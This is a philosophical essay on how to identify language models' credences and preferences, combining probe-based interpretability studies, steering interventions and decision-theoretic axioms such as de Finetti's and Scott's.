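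Chalmers wants to identify AI systems' degrees of belief, but his methods are still far from able to do this. He says that probes do not obviously extend to probabilities, and the same is true of sparse auto-encoders, which are networks that break activations down into many separate features. A model's written reasoning may include probabilities, but it often misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

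### Training a probe

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give a more practical reason to examine a model's internal states, which concerns only the evidence for beliefs. They argue that the usual ways of getting honest answers from people do not work on language models.

One of these is the Brier score, a rule for paying forecasters. Someone who reports a probability $x$ receives $1-(1-x)^2$ pounds if the proposition is true and $1-x^2$ pounds if it is false. A person with a credence of 0.3 maximises her expected payment by reporting 0.3, which gives her 79p on average, compared with 75p if she reports 0.5. Like a bet, the scheme needs a credible incentive, which is hard to give a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein add that language models do not plan far ahead, though this was truer of models in 2024 than it is of today's coding agents.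 But if researchers have a model's parameters, they can read every activation, alter any activation and see how the output changes, and restart the model from the same state as often as they like.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a model trained only to predict text might still track the truth, because doing so helps with prediction. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success, though humans track the truth about many things. Some critics say the models' training makes it pointless to look for credences inside them, but Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it.

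The usual tool is a probe. In its simplest form, a researcher trains one as follows.

1. Collect sentences on several topics and label each one true or false.
2. Run the language model on each sentence and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last token. Call this list of numbers $h$.
3. Find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
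4. Test the probe on sentences about topics that it did not meet in training.

The probe's input is the model's activations, not the sentence itself. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the fit gives $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$.

| Sentence | Role | $h$ | $w \cdot h + b$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | training, true | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
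| Rome is in Spain | training, false | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Whales are mammals | training, true | (3, 3) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Frogs are birds | training, false | (1, 3) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Copper conducts electricity | test, true | (4, 5) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Glass is a metal | test, false | (2, 5) | −2 | 0.12 |
| This man has kidney disease | unknown | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |

A simpler probe could have used only the first number, classifying a sentence as true whenever that number exceeded 1.5. This probe would have classified all four training sentences correctly but would have wrongly classified the claim that glass is a metal as true. Researchers test probes on new topics to catch such errors.

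The training does not justify reading the last row as a credence of 0.27. If the researcher doubles $w$ and $b$, every verdict stays the same because the dividing line hasn't moved, but the man's figure drops to 0.12. When a line separates the true sentences from the false, as it does here, the size of the weights depends on details such as when the researcher stops the fit. She can use more labelled sentences to set the scale so that about 27% of sentences scoring 0.27 are true. That makes the *probe* well calibrated, but the model may still be overconfident.

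### Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on human labels may learn what people believe, and researchers cannot label questions they can't answer. In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without truth labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The researcher takes a question and makes two texts from it, $x^+$, which ends in "Yes", and $x^-$, which ends in "No". She records the model's activations for both. From each "Yes" activation she subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations, and she does likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. She then fits a probe that makes the following loss as small as possible on average over the questions:

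$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. If a probe gave 0.9 to both "Yes" and "No", this term would be 0.64. But it would also be zero for a probe that gave 0.5 to everything. The term on the right penalises such a probe, because it is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and zero when one of them is 0. After training, the researcher averages $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$ to get a single figure. She must still find out whether high values mean true or false, because a probe with every answer reversed can have the same loss.

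The method suits all-or-nothing belief better than credence. Suppose the model is 30% confident that the man has kidney disease. A probe that reported 0.3 for "Yes" and 0.7 for "No" would be consistent, but the right-hand term would still penalise it by 0.09. Fitting the probe therefore pushes its outputs towards 0 and 1 even where the model is uncertain.

Other early work trained probes on statements labelled true or false. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on language models' activations and tested them on topics left out of the training. Average accuracy ranged from 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Marks and Tegmark then reported that simple linear probes often carried over from one topic to another, and that shifting activations along a probe's direction could make a model treat false statements as true. This is evidence that models use the information the probes detect,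 although a probe that separates true sentences from false ones may still have found something that only correlates with truth.

Some recent work on confidence uses output probabilities instead of probes. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, asked models how far they agreed with 12 health claims, then showed them contrary evidence. For Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, they also measured how widely the model spread its probability over the seven possible answers. In Qwen, the gap between this spread and the model's stated confidence correlated with how far the model changed its mind (r = 0.18). In Llama, the change in the spread correlated with how far the model changed its mind (r = 0.19). Correlations of this size account for less than 4% of the variation. Qi and Lerman call what they measured internal uncertainty, but they computed it from the model's probabilities for its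 answers, so it provides little evidence about the states that produced those probabilities.

### Internal states with a known correct value

A researcher looking for a graded internal state needs something better than true-or-false labels. Ideally, she would know what credence a perfect reasoner would have at each moment and look for that number inside the network. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, made this possible by training small language models on text from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unobserved states and emit a symbol at each step.

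One of their examples is a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. A reader who starts at an unknown point has a credence of 1/3 in each of three states, in which the next digit is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit. If she then sees a 1, she can rule out the first state. A 1 was certain in the second state and had a 50% chance in the third. She should therefore be 2/3 confident that she saw the fixed 1 and a random digit comes next, and 1/3 confident that she saw the random digit and the fixed 0 comes next.

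In general, if $\eta$ is the list of her credences in the hidden states and she sees the symbol $x$, her new credences are

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The table $T^{(x)}$ gives, for each pair of states, the probability that the process emits $x$ and moves from the first to the second. The update is Bayes' rule, and dividing by the denominator, the total probability of seeing $x$, makes the new credences sum to 1.

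These credences contain more than a prediction of the next digit. Before the reader has seen anything, she gives the next digit a 50% chance of being 0. After seeing a 0 and then a 1, she is certain that the next digit is random, so she again gives 0 a 50% chance. But now she also knows that the digit after that will be a 0. An observer who recorded only her prediction of the next digit would miss this difference, though a behaviourist could find it in her later predictions.

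Shai and colleagues trained one network on a process with three hidden states. Each possible set of credences is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state, and the points that a perfect reasoner could reach form a fractal. They used linear regression to match the network's 64-dimensional activations to these points, and found a plane in which the activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern remained when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but it collapsed to the centre of the triangle when they shuffled the credences among the inputs.

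The match might only have reflected the network's next-token predictions, so they also used a process that emits two random bits followed by a third that depends on both. A perfect reasoner can have 36 different sets of credences about this process, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between the correct credences with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The figure for distances between next-token predictions was only 0.31. The network had kept distinctions that did not affect its immediate output, presumably because they would matter later in the sequence.

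This is the clearest case so far of a graded internal state with a known correct value. The network received only symbols, with no indication that there were hidden states. Shai and colleagues decoded credences from the network, but they did not test whether it used them.

### From decoding to intervention

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) addressed this gap in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, which studied how the network arrives at its credences. Bayes' rule processes a sequence one symbol at a time, whereas attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, handles earlier symbols in parallel. They found that attention starts from the average state of the process and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol, with smaller corrections for more distant ones. This produces a distorted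 version of the correct credences, and the next part of the network removes the distortion.

A researcher can test whether a network uses an internal state by overwriting it and checking whether the output changes to match. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained networks on sequences produced by two simulated agents that responded to each other. The networks encoded their credences about each agent in separate parts of their activations, and linear probes recovered them almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the credences about one agent with those appropriate to a different history. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule prescribes for the new credences, although the method did not work for every process. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*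 (2026) also reports that interventions on a network's internal states had the effects that Bayes' rule predicts.

A network can also represent credences about separate matters in separate parts of its activations. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a network on five independent three-state processes whose outputs they had merged into single tokens. Tracking every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take only 10. Over training, the network's activations came to occupy about 10 dimensions. This gives some reason to hope that we could read a model's credence about one patient without decoding everything else it represents.

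All of these networks were small and were trained on data from the processes in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary language models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They gave each model, without further training, 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they had designed for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes could then recover the correct credences about the hidden state, with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and the process. When the researchers overwrote these credences at the last ten positions, in the final third of the layers, the models' predictions followed the new values.

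They also found that, in most cases, a model's activations contained enough information to predict the next letter better than the model did. A mentalist may take this as a reason to look inside the model, since judging by outputs alone would underestimate what it has worked out. But information that never reaches the output is hard to count as confidence that guides what the model does.

Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not hold for processes other than the ones they chose, which have distinctive patterns of credence. They also acknowledge that their interventions may have worked by changing only the part of the internal state that determines the next letter. They could alter the rest of the state and detect the change in later layers, but they did not establish that the change affects later predictions.

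A credence may not lie along a single direction. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) showed Llama-3.2-1B a series of random numbers and examined its estimates of their average and spread. As the average varied, the activations traced a curve. When they pushed the activations in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700, the model's estimate of the average reached 500 on the way, but its estimate of the spread became much too large. The intervention was meant to shift the estimated average, but it also increased the model's uncertainty.

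### From hidden processes to ordinary text

Evidence from text that resembles ordinary language is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) nudged a language model's activations in one of eight directions while it wrote text. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours. He then trained a new model on the text and looked for the correct credences about which direction was active. The best $R^2$ was 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Both models had therefore learned to recognise the directions, and only the small difference between their scores reflects knowledge of how the directions followed one another. According to *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026),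 it remains an open question whether language models represent the hidden variables of real language, such as a word's syntactic role, in this way.

In these experiments, researchers could calculate the correct credence for a hidden Markov model and fit the probe to it. They cannot do this for the doctor's question about the man's kidneys. They could instead use the frequency of the disease among similar patients in a health survey, but the model learned from other data and might reasonably arrive at a different figure. Fitting a probe to the survey could also hide the model's mistakes. If the model's internal estimate were always half the true risk, the regression would double it, and the probe would give 30% for a patient whose risk the model puts at 15%. To discover the error, researchers would have to see which advice the internal state leads to when the stakes change.

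## The case for requiring both

Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that seems to represent its credence that the 70-year-old man has kidney disease, and the reading is 15%. They can check the reading against the model's advice. At a credence of 15%, the model should recommend the test if a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless test, but not if it is four times as bad. If the advice doesn't fit this pattern, the researchers have reason to think the direction measures something else.

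This check treats guiding choice as part of what makes an internal state a credence. Functionalism explains why it might be. Functionalists define every mental state by its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes in combination with other states. On this view, a credence is whatever internal state changes in response to evidence such as a blood result, changes other credences, and combines with utilities to produce choices. Similarly, Gregor Mendel inferred from how pea plants inherit traits that parents pass on separate hereditary factors, and biologists later found the DNA that plays this role.

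For a functionalist, a credence is an internal state that fills a particular role. Patterns of choice and inference define that role and give evidence that some state fills it. A model that gives perfect advice from a memorised list has no such credence, and neither does a model with an internal state that tracks kidney disease perfectly but affects nothing else.

### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein turn this idea into four standards for calling a state in a language model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

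Accuracy requires the state's readings to be mostly right about things the model should know. If the readings are credences, researchers can grade them with a rule such as the Brier score. The standard is there because true beliefs should help to explain why the model performs well. But a model trained entirely on falsified reference books might have a state that obeys the laws of probability, works the same way in every subject and guides all its answers, although most of its readings are wrong. It is more natural to say that this model has false beliefs than that it has none. Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence, and allow that this might suit models trained on specially made data. They prefer accuracy because it is much easier to test. That makes accuracy sensible to use as evidence of belief, but it is doubtful that belief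 itself requires it.

Coherence requires the readings to at least roughly obey the laws of probability and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. If the reading for "this man has kidney disease" is 0.3, the reading for "this man does not have kidney disease" should be 0.7, and the reading for "he has kidney disease and diabetes" should be no higher than 0.3. A state could be accurate about plain statements in every subject and guide the model's advice, yet ignore the word "not" and give 0.3 for both of the first two sentences. The same two philosophers had earlier found that two well-known probing methods failed on negated sentences.

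Uniformity requires one way of reading a model's internal state to work across subjects. Suppose a model stores its credences along a single direction, where high values mean "true" for medical claims but "false" for geographical ones. Within each subject, the representation is accurate and coherent, and the model uses it. But a researcher who trained her probe on geography would read a medical credence of 0.3 as 0.7. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic, because its purpose is to make beliefs findable, and they accept that a model could track the truth in a more piecemeal way. An agent's credences can play their role without all being stored in the same way.

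The use standard requires that the model tends to rely on the state, in the way appropriate to a belief, when it produces its output. A direction might give 0.3 for the man's disease and 0.7 for its negation, with equally good readings on every other subject. If researchers overwrite the 0.3 with 0.9 and the model's advice, bets and later answers all stay the same, the state meets the other three standards but not this one. Researchers can read information from it, but it does not explain the model's behaviour.

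Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing whether a model uses a belief by pushing its representation of that belief towards "false" and checking whether performance suffers. A model asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain should recommend the umbrella. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it might recommend the newspaper. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that such tests are harder for beliefs than for grammar. A researcher who changes a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular knows that "is" should replace "are". But the effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do, because honest and deceptive models give different answers even though both do better with true beliefs.

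### The comparison with decision theory

Decision theorists face the same dependence on goals, and Herrmann and Levinstein take from them the ideas that credences should be coherent and should guide action. But while Savage derived credences from preferences, Herrmann and Levinstein start with a candidate state inside the model, because they doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone.

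A probe may find a state that has no effect on what the model does, and the credences read from the probe may not be coherent. Neither problem arises when a decision theorist derives credences from choices. The theorist picks the credences that fit the choices, so there is no further question of whether the agent uses them, and Savage's axioms guarantee that they are coherent.

The other two standards have no counterpart in Savage's theorem. An agent who is certain that Paris is in Spain can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and a theorist working from choices can ignore how the agent stores its credences. The accuracy standard has a precedent in Donald Davidson's account of how to interpret a stranger. Davidson held that an interpreter has to assume the stranger is right about most things, and it is natural to start with obvious matters such as whether it is raining.

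### Infer, locate, intervene

Combining the two approaches gives a procedure with four steps.

1. Infer a quantity, such as a credence or a utility, from the model's choices across many options.
2. Find a direction in the activations that predicts this quantity, and test it on new cases.
3. Shift the activations along that direction while the prompt stays the same.
4. Check whether the model's choices change as a change in the quantity would imply.

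For a credence, the last step can be demanding. Suppose a model orders the man's test when a missed case is 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as a needless test, but not when it is only twice as bad. These choices fit a credence of 0.3. If the researchers then lower the internal state to 0.08, the model should order the test only when a missed case is 19 times as bad. Changing the credence should also change the model's other expectations. Suppose the model estimates that a blood marker is high in 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. Raising its credence in the disease from 0.3 to 0.6 should then raise its probability of a high marker from 0.31 to 0.52. A direction that only made the model more likely to order tests would change its orders without changing this probability.

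Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, applied the procedure to preferences. They showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, ordinary user requests and harmful requests, and had each model choose which task to do. They estimated a utility for every task from these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activations at the end of each task's text.

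The probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen on tasks outside its training data. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training, the correlations on that topic were still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe can do well by detecting which kinds of task a model usually prefers, so they trained a comparison probe on the output of a separate program that encodes only the text, and it predicted less well. When they told Gemma to play an evil character, the original probe went from scoring harmful tasks 4.5 points below harmless ones to scoring them 1.2 points above. The comparison probe still scored the harmful tasks lower.

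The intervention added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations over the text of one task and subtracted it over the text of the other. At the strongest setting, 6% of the activations' average size, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99% of the time, and it chose that same task about 1% of the time when the signs were reversed. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The probe's direction came from Gemma's default character as a helpful assistant, but it also controlled choices under six other characters, moving the average rate of choosing the task from about 5% to 95%.

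The same kind of intervention produced no comparable change in Qwen, even though the probe had predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's different architecture may be responsible. They completed the procedure for Gemma, but for Qwen they showed only that the probe predicted utilities well. Even for Gemma, they set the strength of the intervention as a fraction of activation size rather than as an amount of utility, so the result shows that choices moved in the right direction but not whether they moved by the right amount.

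These findings are about preference, not credence, but the preference direction also separated true statements from false ones, with a gap between the average scores of 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. This matters for measuring credences because a researcher who steered a model along this direction and saw its choice change could not be sure whether she had made an option seem better or a claim seem truer.

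An earlier study suggests that the first step is worthwhile. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, inferred Gemma-2-9B's attitude to risk from 3,000 choices between gambles and found a direction that predicted it. Steering the model along this direction made its choices more or less risky. A direction obtained by contrasting words about risk with words about safety had little effect on its choices.

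### Reading the strength of a choice

Researchers who can see a model's logits can measure the strength of a choice in one run instead of sampling the model many times. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this for seven models and used repeated sampling or output probabilities for five whose logits they could not see. Each model chose between two investments, A and B, described by their expected return and standard deviation.

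The gap between the logits for "A" and "B" also reflects any liking for the letter A or for the first option. To remove this, Buchanan and Foster swapped the labels, measured the gap again and took half the difference:

$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta u - \Delta u^{\text{swapped}}\right)$$

If the gap in favour of "A" is 3 when A is the riskier investment and 1 when A is the safer one, the model's preference for the riskier investment is 1 and its bias towards A is 2.

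They then fitted a utility of $\mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$, where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\beta$ the aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, with $\beta$ between about 0.003 and 0.011. Differences within this range can change which investment a model prefers. For example, if one investment has an expected return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and another has 8% with 20%, a model prefers the first if its $\beta$ is below 0.0037. On the fitted values, Qwen 3 8B would take the riskier investment and Ministral 3 8B the safer one.

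The models ranked investments consistently, but the strength of their preferences was less stable. Adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others changed the odds between the original two, slightly in some models and greatly in others. A direction in a model's activations that predicts those odds might therefore carry information about which options were offered as well as about the model's attitude to risk. This can't be determined from the logits alone, because the model computes them from an earlier internal state.

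### The missing experiment on credence

No published study appears to have carried out the whole procedure for credences under varied stakes. The closest is *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), which gave models factual questions with four possible answers and, in some phases, the option to abstain. The researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma 3 27B strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and 25 on which it favoured one only slightly. They used the average difference in activations between the two sets as a direction for confidence. Shifting the model's activations against this direction raised its abstention rate on new questions from 28.2% to 66.5%, and shifting them along it lowered the rate to 7.0%.

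This is good evidence that something in those activations controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers chose the questions by how far the model favoured answering over abstaining, so the direction may partly reflect a general readiness to answer. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence and 26% from a change in the rule for when to abstain. However, their measure of the confidence shift includes the change in the probability of abstaining, which is very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain.

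Kumaran and colleagues also measured confidence from output probabilities and self-reports instead of inferring it from choices. In a separate phase, they told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. They didn't combine that phase with the pushes, and they gave the thresholds as instructions, with no gains or losses attached.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 cases from 20 datasets that could supply the stakes. The study kept the evidence in each case fixed and varied how bad each of the two possible errors would be, so that the threshold for acting ranged from 9% to 91%. It compared the models' decisions with the probabilities they stated. An experimenter could use the same cases to infer credences from the decisions alone, look for a direction in the model's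 activations that predicts those credences, and test whether pushing the activations along it changes the point at which the model switches from waiting to acting.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did bring internal states and choices together, in a small maze where the model gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes gave a probability $q(s)$ for each state of the maze $s$, including the model's own position. From the model's moves, the researchers inferred a value $g(s,a)$ for the result of each move $a$. They could then calculate how much expected value the model lost by its actual move:

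$$R = \max_{a'} \sum_s q(s)\,g(s,a') - \sum_s q(s)\,g(s,a)$$

A model that always acted on its decoded beliefs and inferred values would have an $R$ of zero. The average was 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 when it first reasoned in writing, although its decoded beliefs were less precise after reasoning. These figures depend on the inferred values, which predicted only 29% of the model's moves in new states before reasoning and 45% after it, with four moves to choose from. Mistaken values, rather than a failure to act on beliefs, may therefore account for some of $R$. Okcu and colleagues also altered the activations that showed how settled the model was on a move, with little success. They did not overwrite its beliefs about the maze, so it remains unclear whether those beliefs guided its moves.

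### Objections from both sides

A mentalist may object that the standard of use amounts to accepting the behavioural view. If a state has to guide output before it counts as a credence, the Zen monk, who wants nothing, seems to have no credence in rain. The functionalist can reply that the standard requires only a tendency to guide output, which the monk's state may still have. His state also already leads him to expect wet ground.

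A test for use treats the credence as an internal state, not as a pattern of choices. A behaviourist varies the options and records what the model does, whereas a researcher testing for use keeps the options fixed and changes the state. If the model's advice then changes, the state was helping to cause it. The functionalist does concede that choice and inference determine *which* internal state is the credence. A mentalist who rejects even that has to explain what else would make a state a credence about kidney disease rather than, say, a record of how often the prompt mentions kidneys.

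Behaviourists and interpretationists object that requiring an internal state adds nothing once an observer can predict what the system will do. Herrmann and Levinstein give this objection some support by granting that many accounts of belief require no internal representation.

They reply that predicting a model's decisions may not reveal its reasons. They imagine a model that interviews job candidates, recommends some and justifies each recommendation. An observer might predict the recommendations well without knowing whether the model relied on the candidates' qualifications or their race. Similarly, the successful predictions for Qwen did not show that pushing along the preference direction would change its choices.

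A behaviourist can accept all this as a reason to study internal states and still deny that belief requires them. The functionalist replies, as the mentalist does, that a credence must be able to cause the choices it explains. Suppose a model advises against a test, and we explain this by saying that it was only 15% confident the patient had the disease. If nothing inside the model plays that causal role, the explanation is false, however well the 15% figure predicts the model's later choices.

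## Whether an ordering of confidence yields numbers

Suppose an observer has an agent choose, for every pair of propositions, which one to bet on for the same prize, and so learns the agent's complete ordering of confidence. The ordering shows that the agent is more confident that a woman with diabetes has kidney disease than that a 70-year-old man does, but it does not contain the number 0.3. Comparativists hold that a credence of 0.3 is just a place in such an ordering. Their view leaves open whether choices constitute the comparisons or only give evidence of them, but in either case the view fails if the ordering does not determine the number.

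### De Finetti's axioms and a counterexample

A probability function agrees with an ordering if it gives one proposition at least as high a number as another exactly when the agent is at least as confident of it. In 1931 de Finetti set out conditions that an ordering must meet if any probability function is to agree with it. Elliott, in *Comparativism and the Measurement of Belief*, lists them in roughly this form, where $P \succsim Q$ means that the agent is at least as confident of $P$ as of $Q$:

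1. Order. For any two propositions, $P \succsim Q$ or $Q \succsim P$, and if $P \succsim Q$ and $Q \succsim R$, then $P \succsim R$.
2. Non-triviality. The agent is more confident of a tautology than of a contradiction.
3. Minimality. The agent is at least as confident of every proposition as of a contradiction.
4. Additivity. If $R$ is incompatible with both $P$ and $Q$, then $P \succsim Q$ exactly when $(P \text{ or } R) \succsim (Q \text{ or } R)$.

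Suppose a patient has exactly one of five diseases, $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ and $e$. The fourth condition requires an agent that is more confident of $a$ than of $b$ to be more confident of "$a$ or $c$" than of "$b$ or $c$" as well, because $c$ adds the same amount to each.

These conditions look as if they should be enough to guarantee a probability. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that they are not, by finding an ordering that meets all four although no probability function agrees with it. It includes these comparisons, where $\prec$ means that the agent is less confident of the proposition on the left:

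$$\begin{aligned}
\{d\} &\prec \{a,c\}\\
\{b,c\} &\prec \{a,d\}\\
\{a,e\} &\prec \{c,d\}\\
\{a,c,d\} &\prec \{b,e\}
\end{aligned}$$

If a probability function agreed with the ordering, the probabilities on the left of each line would add up to less than those on the right. Adding the four lines together would then give

$$2p(a)+p(b)+2p(c)+2p(d)+p(e) \;<\; 2p(a)+p(b)+2p(c)+2p(d)+p(e)$$

which is impossible, because the two sides are the same.

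Such an ordering can meet de Finetti's conditions, and one is easy to build. We can give the five diseases weights of 1.1, 2, 3.1, 4.1 and 6, and rank every set of diseases by its total weight. This ranking meets all four conditions and includes the first three comparisons above, but it reverses the fourth comparison, because $\{b,e\}$ weighs 8 and $\{a,c,d\}$ weighs 8.3. If we swap those two sets and change nothing else, the result is still an ordering, because no other set weighs between 8 and 8.3. The fourth condition also still holds, because the two sets share no disease and together include all five, so no disease is left to add to both.

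In 1964 the logician Dana Scott found a condition that closes this gap. Imagine two bundles of tickets, where each ticket pays £1 if the patient's disease is in a certain set. The first bundle has one ticket for each of the four sets on the left above, and the second has one for each of the four on the right. Both bundles pay £2 if the disease is $a$, $c$ or $d$ and £1 if it is $b$ or $e$. Yet an agent with this ordering prefers every ticket in the second bundle to its counterpart in the first.

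Scott's axiom rules this out. Suppose two lists of propositions, $P_1, \dots, P_n$ and $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$, contain the same number of true propositions in every possible state of the world. If the agent is at least as confident of $P_i$ as of $Q_i$ for each of the first $n-1$ pairs, it must be at least as confident of $Q_n$ as of $P_n$. As Elliott explains, when there are finitely many propositions, some probability function agrees with an ordering if and only if the ordering satisfies Scott's axiom and the first three conditions.

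### From some probability to exactly one

Scott's axiom guarantees that at least one probability function agrees with the ordering, but there may be many. Suppose an agent compares only two propositions, that the man has kidney disease and that he does not, and is more confident of the second. Every probability of disease below one half then agrees with its ordering.

Ties in confidence narrow the range of possible probabilities. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* gives an example with four states, which could be four possible diagnoses. The agent is equally confident of the second, third and fourth, and as confident of the first as of "the second or the third". If the second has probability $x$, the first has $2x$ and all four together have $5x$, which must equal 1. The first diagnosis therefore has probability 2/5 and the others 1/5 each, although the agent's comparisons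 involved no numbers.

Savage guaranteed a unique probability by assuming a very rich set of states. Whenever an agent is more confident of $P$ than of $Q$, he required that there be a way to divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that the agent would still be more confident of $P$ than of $Q$ combined with any one of them. Repeated coin tosses can supply such events. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose the agent is equally confident of each, and is more confident of the man's disease than of a set of 307 sequences but less confident of it than of a set of 308. Its credence in the disease then lies between 0.2998 and 0.3008, and more tosses can make the interval as narrow as the observer likes.

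A fair lottery can serve the same purpose, with tickets in place of sequences. It assumes only that the agent is equally confident that each ticket will win. That is itself a comparison of confidence, so this method does not use one credence to define another, as the earlier comparison with a 65% ticket did. An observer would also have to test this assumption with a language model, which might favour some ticket numbers over others.

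The method also assumes that the agent can compare any two propositions. Elliott doubts that ordinary people can. They may have no view on whether a world population above 13 billion in 2100 is more likely than drawing a heart next from an old, incomplete pack of cards. Comparativists can represent an ordering with gaps by a set of probability functions, and treat as real only what all the functions have in common. An agent with such gaps might have a credence in some proposition that is no more exact than between 0.2 and 0.4.

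### What "twice as confident" means

Stefánsson defends comparativism with the principle that what is real is whatever all acceptable numerical scales share. Many scales can represent the same comparisons, such as one from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 10, so the particular numbers are a matter of convention. He still has to answer critics who say that an ordering cannot capture "twice as confident".

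His answer treats confidence like mass. We can check without a unit of mass that a stone is twice as massive as a brick, by seeing whether it balances two such bricks on a pair of scales. For confidence, joining two incompatible propositions with "or" corresponds to putting two bricks in the same pan. Suppose an agent is as confident that the woman has kidney disease as that one of 60 particular tickets will win a fair 100-ticket lottery, and as confident that the man has it as that one of 30 particular tickets will win. The 60 tickets divide into two sets of 30, and for each set, the agent is as confident that it contains the winning ticket as that the man has the disease. The agent is therefore twice as confident that the woman has the disease as that the man does.

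This answers the objection whenever the agent has opinions about enough equally likely alternatives. It shows that an ordering can contain information about ratios. Elliott accepts this but argues that the ordering often contains too little of this information, or the wrong information.

### The same ordering with different bets

Suppose a patient has exactly one of three diseases, $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$. An agent is as confident of $A_3$ as of "$A_1$ or $A_2$", and more confident of $A_2$ than of $A_1$. The probability of $A_3$ must be one half, but the probability of $A_2$ could be anything between a quarter and a half. In an example of Elliott's, the agent then chooses between two options with these utilities:

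| | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $A_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second option | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first option has the higher expected utility only if the agent is more than twice as confident of $A_2$ as of $A_1$. Suppose it chooses the first option on Monday and the second on Tuesday, although neither its confidence ordering nor its utilities have changed. The natural explanation is that it has become less confident of $A_2$ relative to $A_1$. A comparativist cannot give this explanation, because she holds that an agent's credences cannot change unless its ordering does.

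She can reply that the ordering would have changed if it had included a lottery. On Monday the agent would have been more confident of $A_2$ than of a one-in-three chance, and on Tuesday less confident. This holds for agents who have opinions on lotteries, but an agent could surely be much more confident of one disease than of another without having considered any lottery. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* supports Elliott here with a theorem that gives conditions under which an agent's preferences and comparisons together fix a single probability function, even where the comparisons alone do not.

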